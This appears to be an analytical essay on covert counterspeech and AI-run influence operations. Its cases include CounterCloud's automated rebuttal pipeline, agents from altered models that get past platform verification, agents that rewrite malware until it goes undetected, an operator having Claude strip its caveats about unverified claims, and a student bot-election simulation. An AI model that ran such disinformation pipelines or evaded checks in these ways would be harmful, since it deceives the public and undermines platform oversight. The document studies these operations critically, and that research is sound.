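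Rivalry may explain only part of that resemblance. The French operation was already using invented locals and mocking cartoons against jihadists in Mali, and it had its parody Russian ready before there were many Russian accounts to provoke it. Covert operations also tend to look alike even without contact. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), a study of pro-Western campaigns in the Middle East and Central Asia, notes the narrow range of tactics that such operators use. The direct replies, the answering cartoon and the amateur investigations are better evidence that each side was reacting to the other. Their aims only partly overlapped. The Russian accounts campaigned for Touadéra and against his rival François Bozizé, whereas Graphika found no French accounts discussing the election's candidates.

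Some of those accused belonged to neither side. Several Russian accounts called Corbeau News, a Central African publication critical of Russia, "fake news". One claimed to be a repentant former Corbeau journalist, and another passed on the confession and advised people to always check information. Humez named three accounts as French agents, but only two were in the network that Facebook removed. The French side made doubtful accusations too. Graphika could not establish whether or how the page with the Russian telephone number was connected to the Russian operation.

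Some of these accusations were probably mistakes and others deliberate smears. Graphika sees the suspicion they cast on real users as one of the most damaging effects of such operations. But it treats accused accounts as innocent partly because Facebook did not remove them, so it could mistake a fake account that Facebook missed for a real user who was falsely accused.

### An audience for the campaign, but hardly for the quarrel

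French accounts reposted the same item as many as 31 times, but few users outside the two operations seem to have engaged with the French posts. The most popular Bangui Square video had 151 views when the platforms removed the network, and most of the videos had fewer than 100.

The Russian pages got more engagement when they were not arguing with anyone. Ordinary posts on the president's page drew 100 to 300 reactions, and a post the operators paid to promote drew about 3,600. Advertisements on several other pages got five to twenty times the usual engagement. The contest model assumes that a side's share of posts determines its share of attention. Here the French network had more Facebook accounts but only a tiny fraction of the Russian network's followers, so established pages and paid distribution seem to have mattered more than the number of accounts posting.

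Likes are a poor measure of influence in this country, though. Jendoubi describes its internet users as a small, mostly male urban elite whose opinions reach people offline through newspapers, radio and conversation. A post with no likes might still have reached a journalist who repeated it. There is no record of this happening with the French posts, but it could not have shown up in engagement figures.

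### Is covert counterspeech a mistake?

Graphika concludes that setting up more covert operations to counter covert ones "is not a solution". It gives two reasons, and the case supports one better than the other.

The better-supported reason is the risk of exposure. In 2018, researchers at the French foreign and armed forces ministries warned in a joint report that clandestine attempts at "manipulating the manipulators" could destroy the source's credibility and strengthen its opponents. Two years later, Facebook exposed people associated with the French military doing roughly what the report had advised against. Facebook's automated systems had already removed some of their accounts, and the remaining ones constantly shared one another's posts, which left evidence that they were connected. A Russian propagandist who accused France of running trolls could now cite Facebook. Graphika does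 not measure whether Central Africans thought less of France as a result, but the accusation was true and France's opponents could keep using it.

The other reason is that fake accounts and doctored evidence make the public more suspicious of all online discussion. This is plausible in general, but the group had 34 members, and an operation that almost nobody noticed can't have had much effect on a national debate, good or bad.

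The campaigns in *Unheard Voice* provide a second test. They ran for nearly five years and consistently promoted the interests of the United States and its allies. The average tweet received 0.49 likes, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the U.S. military. According to Risky Business' *The Case Against Western Propaganda*, reporting on the campaigns probably had more impact than the campaigns themselves. However, two videos from sham news outlets received hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, including one about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

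Both reports cover only campaigns that platforms caught, so successful ones may be missing. The French effort may have failed for reasons other than its secrecy. It relied on crude jokes and had almost no followers, and an openly French account with the same videos might have done just as badly. There is no similar country where nobody answered the Russian accounts, so it is impossible to say whether the French replies kept anyone from believing those accounts. France has since tried answering Russian claims under its own name, which at least removes the risk of exposure.

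The Russian effort survived. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes leaked documents from a network that Prigozhin's associates used to run and that Russia's foreign intelligence service now supervises. The network has worked in about 30 countries and had a budget of about $7.3 million for ten months of 2024. That May, it spent more on the Central African Republic than on any other country. But Facebook's two takedowns did not stop the Russians either, so their survival is weak evidence about counterspeech in particular.

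### The same quarrel with software

Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, began working for the Russians in November 2019, the month the French opened their "anti fake news" group. *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* (Peruchon, 2024) reports his account of the job. Each morning he collected what people were saying about Russia and the government, then wrote an article denying whatever the critics had said. He started at about €45 an article, and journalists took about €15 to place the pieces in newspapers. At his peak he earned €766 a month.

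A language model could take over Yalike's morning reading and the denials. It could also answer each critic separately, whereas Yalike produced articles. It could not so easily replace his contacts at the newspapers, or the experts he found to defend the government on a radio station that Russian agents had set up. Peruchon reports that barely a tenth of the population had internet access and that almost two thirds could not read. Yalike also says that the Russian side paid young people about €3 each to protest against the United Nations mission. A counterspeech bot on Facebook could not have answered the radio broadcasts, and could have challenged the protests only after photographs of them appeared online.

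Automation would make it much easier to expose fake accounts, and also to accuse real people. Suppose that 100 of the country's 122,000 Facebook users were fake, and that a bot checked every account, caught all the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the real users. It would accuse about 1,200 real people, twelve for every fake. Kossipé and Humez had to pick their targets one at a time, which kept the number of victims small.

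Software could also misjudge its audience, as the French accounts suggest. Much of the attention they received came from their own network and from the Russians. In such a forum, a bot that learned to repeat whatever drew the most replies would learn mainly from its opponent, and its engagement could rise while the public stayed away. Even without automation, the French operators kept posting in the group without an audience, and were still doing so in October 2020, eleven months after they opened it.

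## CounterCloud and the AI-run influence networks of 2026

In April 2023 an anonymous engineer using the name Neapaw began building software that could do much of Ephrem Yalike's job. The system, CounterCloud, searched for articles and tweets that clashed with its assigned politics, which were pro-American, anti-Russian, pro-Biden and anti-Trump. It selected which ones to answer and wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists. The rebuttals went only to a password-protected test site, so the public never saw them.

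### How CounterCloud worked

CounterCloud's developer gave the system one set of narratives to promote and another to oppose, then connected it to news feeds and a list of Twitter accounts with predictable politics. PGI, a security company that investigates influence operations, names RT, Sputnik and The Daily Beast among the sources. Russian state media publishes so much that the system received a new article to counter every few minutes.

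A module called the gatekeeper judged whether each article was worth answering, which a football result, for example, would not be. If an article passed, the software sent its text to a language model, at first ChatGPT, with instructions for countering it. The methods included inventing a story or a historical event and casting doubt on the original's accuracy. The software varied tone and structure at random so that the rebuttals would not look alike.

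It then invented a journalist to suit the article's language and likely location, with a biography and a photograph. Some articles also got fake reader comments or a recording of a newsreader summarising them. The same process generated Twitter replies to opponents and likes for allies, but the software displayed these on the test site instead of sending them.

CounterCloud ran for three days without human intervention. The developer then spent two more weeks rebuilding it around a freely available model and ran it for another two days, with results almost as good. The project took two people two months, and running it cost less than $400 a month. At its reported output of 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, that is about 19 cents an item, between the one-dollar and one-cent prices in the contest model. This figure excludes the builders' time and the accounts that a real operation would have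 to buy.

The developer also said that the output was convincing 90 percent of the time. PGI objects that the developer never explained how this was measured. No outside readers took part, so the figure is weak evidence of persuasion. CounterCloud also had no opponent that could reply. RT never saw the rebuttals, and every exchange ended after one answer.

### Why a rebuttal machine is also a disinformation machine

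In one of CounterCloud's recordings, a newsreader's voice says there is no evidence for a Russian politician's claim that the government in Kyiv was behind terrorist attacks. A charity's counterspeech bot might have published the same sentence. But CounterCloud could also have answered the politician with an invented historical event. Its gatekeeper would not have stopped this, because it checked whether an article was worth arguing with, not whether the answer was true.

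A counterspeech bot also has to leave accurate articles unanswered. CounterCloud had no such rule, so it would have countered an accurate report as readily as a false one. The developer made it anti-Trump partly so that it would have Western journalists to argue with as well as Russian ones.

CounterCloud would have needed only new narratives and feeds to argue for the other side. The developer chose Russia against the United States as a test case and said that any other pair would have worked. The developer also found disagreeing much easier than making a fresh argument, since the opponent supplies the topic and the points to answer, so someone building a propaganda machine has a practical reason to start with rebuttals. To turn CounterCloud into an honest counterspeaker, its builders would have had to add fact-checking, which would make each reply more expensive, and put a real name on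 the articles, which would give up the disguise.

Sellers of influence software have also presented it as a defence against disinformation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the maker of the Claude models, describes one such platform, aimed at Malaysian voters. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and its operators fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician. They also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

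### A propaganda site before and after AI

About four months after CounterCloud's first full run, DC Weekly, an active propaganda site, adopted a similar method. The site looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation. At first it mostly republished articles from far-right and state-run media under invented bylines. In September 2023 its articles' wording became original. Some articles still contained the instructions to the language model, including requests to criticise American support for Ukraine.

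Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the switch. They collected nearly 23,000 articles from April to November 2023 and identified 20 September as the likely date of the switch. Afterwards the site more than doubled its daily output. Its range of topics nearly doubled, expanding to crime and international affairs, which made it look more like an ordinary newspaper.

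They then asked 880 American adults to read articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from either before or after the switch. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site. The comparison was fairly demanding because much of the earlier material came from outlets with human writers. Wack had thought that the higher volume might bring sloppier articles, according to *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025).

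Researchers asked the participants to read an article, so the result does not show how many Americans would have come across DC Weekly on their own. Doubling the output therefore did not necessarily double the influence. The researchers also caution that the operators may have made other changes in the same month, and that other campaigns may differ.

### Handing the accounts to agents

DC Weekly used a model to write. By 2026 some operators were also using agents to run the accounts. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a *New York Times* investigation published in September, reports that American officials and security experts traced such campaigns to Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and to two private Israeli firms. All of them used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false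 information about politics and current events. The officials said developers had altered the models so the agents could get past user verification checks.

One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents published posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election, and commented on other posts to increase their engagement. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the comments had little success.

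Sellek denied that the company runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models, meant to improve detection. Posting on both sides fits that account, since a test needs no political preference. It also fits an attempt to stir up conflict, or the two-sided strategy in Denter and Ginzburg's model. Sellek's account doesn't explain why the test had to involve voters, since IntelEye ran it on live platforms during a campaign. The developer of CounterCloud was tempted to release it to see how people engaged with it, but decided that doing so would mean spreading disinformation.

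With nine accounts in ten failing, each working account costs ten times the purchase price, or ten dollars if accounts sell for a dollar each.

### How much the software did alone

Most of the operations in Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, left more of the work to people than IntelEye did. In several of the nine influence cases, Claude took the place of a sub-editor in an existing newsroom. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster used it for screen captions and voiceover scripts, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn local news and polls into Russian-language articles. When Claude marked claims as unverified, one operator told it to remove the caveats.

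In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had set up, and to manage its staff. Claude drafted contracts requiring loyalty to the president and to Russia, scored journalists' articles against political criteria and recommended whom to dismiss.

Other operators automated more. One man in rural Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested invented news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. He rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed him or paid for the work.

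In the most conversational case, people working for media outlets of the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had a shared agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who apparently did not know that software was writing the messages. It kept its instructions, including banned words and ways to avoid detection, in permanent files, so it could continue without a person directing each session.

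In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America that mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports to an unknown superior. The operation ran a front called the Social Research Center, which hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees, not a model, appear to have produced much of the center's published research.

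The companies' reports and the *Times* investigation probably cover different parts of the market. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch what customers ask their models to do, but they can't see an operator who downloads a model and runs it privately, as the groups in the *Times* investigation did. The two companies may therefore know least about the operators who automate most.

### Output and audience

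Anthropic concludes that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. In one operation, a French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. The agency rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, and almost nobody outside the network reacted to the ones Anthropic checked.

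Meta's August report gives follower counts for the networks it removed, which vary widely. A Russian network invented an "International Burke Institute" with fictitious analysts who spoke in AI-generated videos. It spent $6,400 on advertising and attracted about 200 followers on each of Facebook and Instagram. The Israeli operation behind the "Mother-Child" arrangement spent about $100 on advertising and had about 248,000 Instagram followers. Meta does not name the firm or say how many of those followers were real people.

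| Operation | Output or accounts | Recorded audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company's fake newsrooms | At least 8,913 articles | Little observable engagement | Anthropic |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | No sign of reaching the wider public | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | 15 accounts and 9 Pages | About 200 followers on each platform | Meta |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 working accounts | "Not very successful", by its co-founder's account | The Jerusalem Post |
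| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | 35 accounts | About 79,400 Instagram followers | Meta |
| Israeli network for hire | 1,259 accounts and 4 Pages | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Page followers | Meta |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Daily scripts and posts | Daily FM broadcasts and local news coverage | Anthropic |

An account can have many followers and little influence. The Iranian operators in the table posed as students, activists and graphic designers in American cities and shared anti-Republican memes. They also wrote to prominent politicians and news organisations to propose working together. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek summary of a story by the news site Axios, reports that none of these proposals succeeded.

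Anthropic rates reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Of the eight operations Anthropic rated, only Radio Lengo Songo reached Category Four. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi videos Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. The scale measures how far material travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

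Influence operations reached the most people through outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found this with Russian state radio and television. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a similar finding by OpenAI, that operators who placed false stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those who relied on fake social media accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) says that an Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, even though the operators seldom used ChatGPT to write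 campaign material.

A defender who ranked these operations by their number of bot comments would therefore have misjudged them, rating the LKM network far more dangerous than a local radio station.

AI-made material can attract a large audience, though. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels with synthetic presenters that mixed real war news with invented events. Their success suggests that the use of AI alone doesn't explain the small audiences of LKM and the Burke Institute. But people who want views can drop any subject that doesn't attract viewers, while a propagandist has to keep returning to the client's message.

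Some of the figures are also low because Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still planning it. In several cases it banned them before they could build an audience. The operators' own figures may be too high. The Malaysian platform's dashboard credited its fake accounts with millions of views and likes for a senior official, a number that Anthropic could not verify. A customer could also set a target for artificial views, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. The contractor could therefore inflate the figures that a client might use to judge the service.

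None of these 2026 figures measures a change in opinion. The DC Weekly experiment surveyed readers' opinions but could not measure the site's reach.

### Governments that want answers to their critics

Several governments or their agencies have used AI to prepare replies to opponents. Anthropic identified three Iranian state-aligned operations that followed a doctrine called *jihad al-tabyin*, or explanatory jihad, which treats propaganda as a religious duty to explain. They used Claude to plan campaigns, create personas and turn government intelligence bulletins into posts that seemed to come from independent voices. Anthropic calls some of this material counter-narrative content. Its targets included the Bahá'ís, a religious minority that Iran persecutes, so a counterspeech label does not show which side is replying to the other.

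One operation managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation also compiled dossiers on United Nations investigators who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as their own.

The case closest to an automatic reply system involved S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. An account acting for the company used Claude to sort social media posts from Iran and the Gulf by the writer's location, politics and social group. The results went into Arabic briefings, written in the style of official communications, that reported public sentiment and recommended counternarratives. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf but does not name a government that ordered the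 work.

The same account had Claude write posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government, and created more than 255 synthetic accounts. If someone had connected the synthetic accounts to the recommended counternarratives, the result would have resembled CounterCloud, with a government customer choosing what to oppose. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the synthetic accounts.

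These cases show that there is a market for covert replies to critics, but no government in them commissioned a bot to find hostile posts and reply without human approval.

### Opponents in the same countries

Automated or partly automated networks with opposing aims were active in some of the same countries in 2026. Meta traced one to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, and it resembled CounterCloud more closely than any other network in Meta's report. It used language models to write articles, credited them to fictitious authors who had their own social media accounts, and warned readers in ten countries about Russian influence. Some of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession, which suggests that a script controlled them. Meanwhile, Russian networks posed as local news outlets in Ukraine and the European Union to promote weariness with the war. About 500 accounts followed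 the pro-Ukrainian network on Instagram, and about 1,300 followed the Pages of one of the Russian networks.

In the Iranian case, both sides used the same model, Claude. State-aligned operators used it to build lists that included opposition figures, and the People's Mojahedin used it against the Iranian government and against supporters of the former royal family, a rival opposition camp.

Neither Meta nor Anthropic reports an exchange between these opponents. Anthropic says it cannot follow an operation once the content is published, so it could have missed an argument between the two Iranian sides. Meta can see the comments on its own platforms, and in 2020 it publicised the quarrel between the French and Russian networks as the first of its kind. Since Meta has not reported a second, that is some evidence that none took place on its platforms, but the 2026 report summarises each network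 only briefly and may have left one out.

A likely explanation is that operators used their bots to promote their own content, which doesn't require finding an opponent. The Israeli network's accounts commented under its own posts, and an Iranian network aimed at Africa did the same to look popular. LKM's commenters promoted LKM's articles. In the contest model's terms, these networks could produce very large volumes at a reply ratio close to zero, competing for attention without arguing.

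Anthropic's clearest example of software reacting to opposing software is a cyber-espionage operation, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When they had, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until the products no longer raised an alarm. The agents got a clear result from each test, detected or not detected. A bot arguing in a comment section gets a much less useful signal, because the next reply might come from a reader who has changed their mind, one who is merely annoyed, or another bot.

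## Capture the Narrative, a simulated election contested by bots

For four weeks in September and October 2025, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney ran Capture the Narrative, a competition in which teams of students used opposing bots to sway a simulated presidential election. The country, the Republic of Kingston, and the platform, Legit Social, were invented, and the voters were language models. The competition is the closest experiment to two automated sides competing for the same audience, and unlike the real networks of 2026, it ended in a vote that the organisers could count. But it had no honest counterspeaker, because both sides were influence operations that made things up.

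### How Kingston worked

The 108 registered teams came from 18 universities. The organisers assigned them alternately to Victor Hawthorne, the left-leaning candidate, and Marina Castillo, the right-leaning one. Only 42 teams reached the scoreboard. Each team could run one account by hand and up to 40 through software, and all these accounts looked like ordinary users.

In *On Capturing the Narrative*, Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026) describe the system they built. Each of the 4,000 simulated citizens started with a profile of 40 attributes, such as age, job, opinions and political leaning. A program moved the citizens between browsing, reacting to posts, writing their own and reading the news. After each interaction, a partly random formula determined whether a citizen's opinions or choice of candidate changed. Only the citizens could vote, and nothing outside the simulation could affect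 them.

Seven other simulated characters were more prominent: two journalists, two columnists, the two candidates and the outgoing president. The journalists and columnists drew partly on what was circulating on Legit Social, so a team could also reach voters by getting a post into the news.

Teams earned points through a "story score" and an "engagement score." The story score was meant to measure influence. When a citizen's opinion or preferred candidate changed, the software credited every team whose posts that citizen had read since the previous update. Changes close to election day counted for more, and teams got a bonus when their candidate led a weekly poll or a journalist quoted them. The engagement score counted likes and reposts, with extra weight for posts that reached the homepage.

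Even the story score favoured volume, because it credited a citizen's change of mind to the teams whose posts the citizen had read, whether or not those posts caused the change. A team that got every citizen to read one of its posts between updates would have shared the credit for every change, including those its rivals caused.

### Seven million posts and 71 votes

The teams' bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of everything on the platform. That is nearly 1,800 posts for each voter, or about 63 a day.

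The bots' posts cost very little. Teams had budgets of between nothing and 100 Australian dollars, according to daily.dev's *Wargame exercise shows how social media manipulation works*, a summary of a news report. Even if all 108 teams had spent 100 dollars, each post would have cost about 0.15 Australian cents, close to the lowest price in the contest model. At that price, human writers in the model had 0.2 percent of the feed, whereas Kingston's citizens kept about 40 percent because software wrote their posts too, roughly 40 a day for each citizen. Few real people post that much, so the same bots would probably have taken a much larger share of a real forum.

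Hawthorne won with 51.28 percent of the vote. To find out whether the bots had changed the outcome, the organisers reran the simulation without the teams' content, as UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025) explains. Castillo won the rerun. UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* gives her share as 50.5 percent, leaving Hawthorne with 49.5 percent. The bots therefore appear to have added 1.78 percentage points to his share.

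If all 4,000 citizens voted, Hawthorne got 2,051 votes with the bots and 1,980 without them. That is a swing of 71 votes, or one for every 100,000 bot posts. It changed the winner because the election was already close, and 21 votes would have been enough.

Using a re-run as the baseline was better than comparing opinion before and after the campaign. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), a study of rival campaigns among simulated people, found that their opinions change even when nobody is campaigning. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed some of that drift to the bots.

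However, the organisers describe only one re-run, and chance affected both runs. If every vote were an independent coin toss, two elections with identical content would differ by 1.78 points or more about one time in nine. The citizens' settled loyalties would make the real variation smaller, while a news story that reached everyone at once could make it larger. Running the same election twenty times with the bots and twenty times without them would show how much results vary by chance. Hammond Pearce, who led the competition, said that "the bots swung the election". Until someone does those runs, that is a reasonable reading of one comparison but not an established result. He also suggested imagining the effect of a full year of such campaigning, but a four-week total is not enough to tell whether the effect would grow, level off or reverse.

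### Net and gross persuasion

The 1.78 points measure net persuasion, the difference between what the two sides achieved. Gross persuasion is the total number of votes that both sides' bots moved, in either direction.

Vote totals can't show how many citizens the bots persuaded. The election result would be the same if Hawthorne's bots won over 71 citizens and Castillo's won over nobody, or if Hawthorne's won over 800 and Castillo's 729. Bots would have moved fewer than 2 percent of the voters in the first case and 38 percent in the second.

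The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to stop. In the second case, a small swing might persuade Castillo's supporters that bots are a waste of money, but if they withdrew theirs and nothing else changed, they would lose another 729 votes. Two sides can therefore have to keep paying for a contest that seems to have almost no effect. The 2018 estimate that bots barely shifted average opinion in the Brexit debate on Twitter is ambiguous in the same way, because the bots could have been weak or they could have been strong and offset each other.

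Comparing individual citizens across the two runs would help a little by showing how many voted differently. But some would have done so by chance, and the comparison would miss citizens whom one side won over in the first week and the other won back in the fourth.

A better test would add two more runs, one with only Hawthorne's bots and one with only Castillo's. The bots would have to run live, because a replay of one side's recorded posts would include replies to opponents who were no longer there and miss openings that a live bot would have taken. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* suggests this would matter, since in its main test a campaign's success depended on when its opponent acted. It also found that language models assigned to one side do not always argue for it, so some of the seven million posts may have helped the wrong candidate.

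### Did the teams escalate?

Of the 44 students who described their strategy afterwards, seven said they had switched to spamming. They had planned "cohesive and subtle influence" (quoted by Vassar and colleagues), then realised that the points rewarded quantity. This is escalation in volume, but the scoring system seems to have caused it, and the same students might have spammed just as much with no opponent. Vassar and colleagues give a total for the four weeks but no daily figures or count of replies between the sides, so readers can't calculate a reply ratio or tell whether one side's surges followed the other's.

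The number of competitors may also have increased the volume of posts. UNSW's *Groundbreaking competition shines spotlight on social media manipulation* announced prizes of $5,000, $2,500 and $1,500 for the top three teams, so even teams working for the same candidate were rivals. In the contest model, total spending rises from half the prize with two contestants to nearly all of it with 42. Two governments arguing over a real election would not have this reason to post more.

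Some tactics were plainly reactions to other teams. Mackey-Laws (2025) reports in *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* that some groups posted while their competitors were offline, and others flooded particular citizens with messages to drown out everyone else. Teams copied whatever was trending. Some set up shared servers to promote one another's posts, and one team had 39 of its bots like whatever the fortieth had written, which was enough to put the post at the top of the trending page. As in the Central African case, whether the platform displayed posts prominently mattered more than how many there were.

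The tone got harsher because attacks drew more reactions than praise. Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026), an article by the organisers, quotes one finalist: "We needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement." Most teams still avoided hate speech. They preferred misleading statistics and imitations of news outlets, which Pearce considers more dangerous because they look respectable. Some teams posed as extremist supporters of the other candidate to discredit that side.

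But some of these tactics predated the contest. Of the 42 students who described a plan before it began, five planned to use extremist personas or stir up conflict, and eleven planned to post constantly to dominate the feed. A study of escalation might otherwise attribute these tactics to provocation by a rival. The conflict could not spread to other platforms because the contest had only one.

The students' own reluctance also weakened. Before the competition, most of those surveyed agreed that deliberately spreading misinformation would make them feel guilty, but afterwards most did not. Only 83 of the original 256 respondents answered the second survey, and everyone knew that no real voter would be deceived, so the result may be a poor guide to how a paid operator would feel. It still suggests that people's scruples don't reliably restrain an automated campaign, at least when the audience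 doesn't seem real.

### Bots, voters and who could tell them apart

The organisers write that Legit Social became a "closed loop" in which "bots talked to bots". The citizens were also software, so a team's bot could spend its time persuading another team's bot, which had no vote. According to Mackey-Laws, some teams could identify citizens with up to 85 percent accuracy and wrote posts for individual citizens.

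The students were less sure that they could distinguish citizens from rival bots: 40 percent said they could, 27 percent said they found it difficult and 32 percent were neutral. Vassar and colleagues combine the last two groups to conclude that 59 percent were unable to tell, but this counts neutral students as unable to tell. The survey also measured students' confidence, not their accuracy. Taking part did not make students more confident about spotting bots in general, although the organisers had hoped it would.

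A counterspeech bot meant to answer influence bots and leave ordinary people alone would have the same difficulty. Even with 85 percent accuracy it would make a lot of mistakes, and nobody in Kingston was penalised for such mistakes.

### Scepticism as a target

The winning team, CtN_QUT from Queensland University of Technology, placed fourth on points. The top four teams went to a final in Sydney, where judges chose the winner after presentations. The other three finalists had worked for Castillo, who lost, so a high score evidently did not guarantee votes.

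CtN_QUT impressed the judges by concentrating on undecided voters in the last week. The team found that these voters wanted credible evidence before trusting either candidate, and reported that scepticism towards Hawthorne then fell sharply. Pearce concluded that "reducing scepticism in a flood of misinformation can be just as powerful as persuasion".

The evidence for this is weak. Other teams were campaigning for Hawthorne in the same week, and there was no comparison group of undecided voters whom CtN_QUT did not target. The two ideas are also hard to separate, because getting a voter to stop doubting a candidate is a form of persuasion.

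Still, the remark is relevant to what a counterspeaker should aim for. If an attacker only wants to create doubt, giving readers a source they have good reason to believe could help more than winning the next exchange. But CtN_QUT was running an influence operation when it made voters less sceptical, and readers are often right to be sceptical of posts from hidden campaigners. A counterspeaker would want readers to trust the hospital's statement more without also trusting Marta more, and nobody tested in Kingston whether that can be done.

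### What simulated voters can show

The organisers' formula set how easily the simulated citizens changed their minds. With a different setting, the same posts would have produced a different swing, so the 1.78 points are not a forecast for any real election.

There is some evidence that language models can stand in for people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's estimates of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. This is a strong correlation, but it shows only that larger real effects tended to go with larger simulated ones, and it would be just as high if every simulated effect were ten times too big.

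Simulations sometimes exaggerate persuasion. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) compared Republican readers with simulated copies matched by age, gender, race and attitudes, and found that the model overestimated how well its rewritten news would work. If Kingston's voters were also too easy to persuade, the simulation would overstate each side's gross effect. The net effect might be too large or too small, depending on how the errors offset.

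*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) also notes that models' survey answers vary less than people's and lean towards the opinions of younger, more liberal groups. Kingston's citizens elected the right-leaning candidate when left to themselves, so any such lean did not decide the baseline result. It could still have made them more receptive to Hawthorne's bots than to Castillo's. A model may also change its position simply because it tends to agree with whatever it has just read. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes the effect of this tendency on models' judgements about changing their minds as largely unexamined.

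Unlike the tired readers in the contest model, the simulated citizens also could not leave. They kept reading however bad the feed became, so the teams lost no audience by posting too much. In a real forum, 63 bot posts a day for every member might have driven everyone away before election day.

The simulation is therefore better evidence about the people running the bots than about the public, because real students chose to spam, copy and attack when doing so earned points. But they were mostly computing students playing a game, so professional operators with a client and something to lose might behave differently.

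Vassar and colleagues propose changing the incentives in later editions by crediting lasting changes of opinion and giving each additional post less weight. The reduced weight would work like the rising costs that reduce spending in the contest model. They also plan a defensive side, with points for identifying and neutralising rival bots. UNSW said the competition would return in 2026 with a new story. A version for schools, Day of AI Australia's *On the Fence*, was scheduled for 2 to 13 November 2026. Pupils in Years 7 to 10 each deploy up to three agents to influence the animals of Coolabah Creek, who vote on whether to adopt a new health product or keep their higher-quality feed.

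Finding and neutralising bots is closer to a platform's work than to counterspeech. To test counterspeech, the organisers would need a team whose bots could reply to false posts but could not remove them or lie. They could then run the election with and without that team to see whether its replies protected any voters or just added to the 63 posts a day.

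## Counterspeech experiments on people

Kingston's voters changed their minds according to a formula. To find out how real people respond to rebuttals, several research teams have replied to hateful posts on Twitter, now called X, and recorded what happened next. The author might delete the post or write fewer like it, and bystanders might stop liking it or start opposing it. Most experiments have focused on the authors, although human counterspeakers mostly write for the bystanders.

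These experiments test real counterspeech on real members of the public, but none involves an influence operation. Nearly all deal with hate speech by ordinary users rather than state propaganda, and the counterspeaker usually replies only once.

### What a reply from a person does to the author

Early experiments on Twitter were encouraging. Munger (2017) found that replies could reduce racist harassment, and that the effect depended on who sent them. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) compared several common strategies and found empathy the most promising. More users deleted their xenophobic tweets when a counterspeaker described how such messages had affected someone from the targeted group.

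Several members of Hangartner's team then compared different appeals to empathy. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,102 users who had posted xenophobic tweets, whom they had randomly assigned to receive either no reply or one of four kinds. One kind asked the user to imagine belonging to the targeted group, and another to remember being attacked online. A third mentioned a friend or colleague whom such tweets had hurt, and the fourth simply disapproved of the language.

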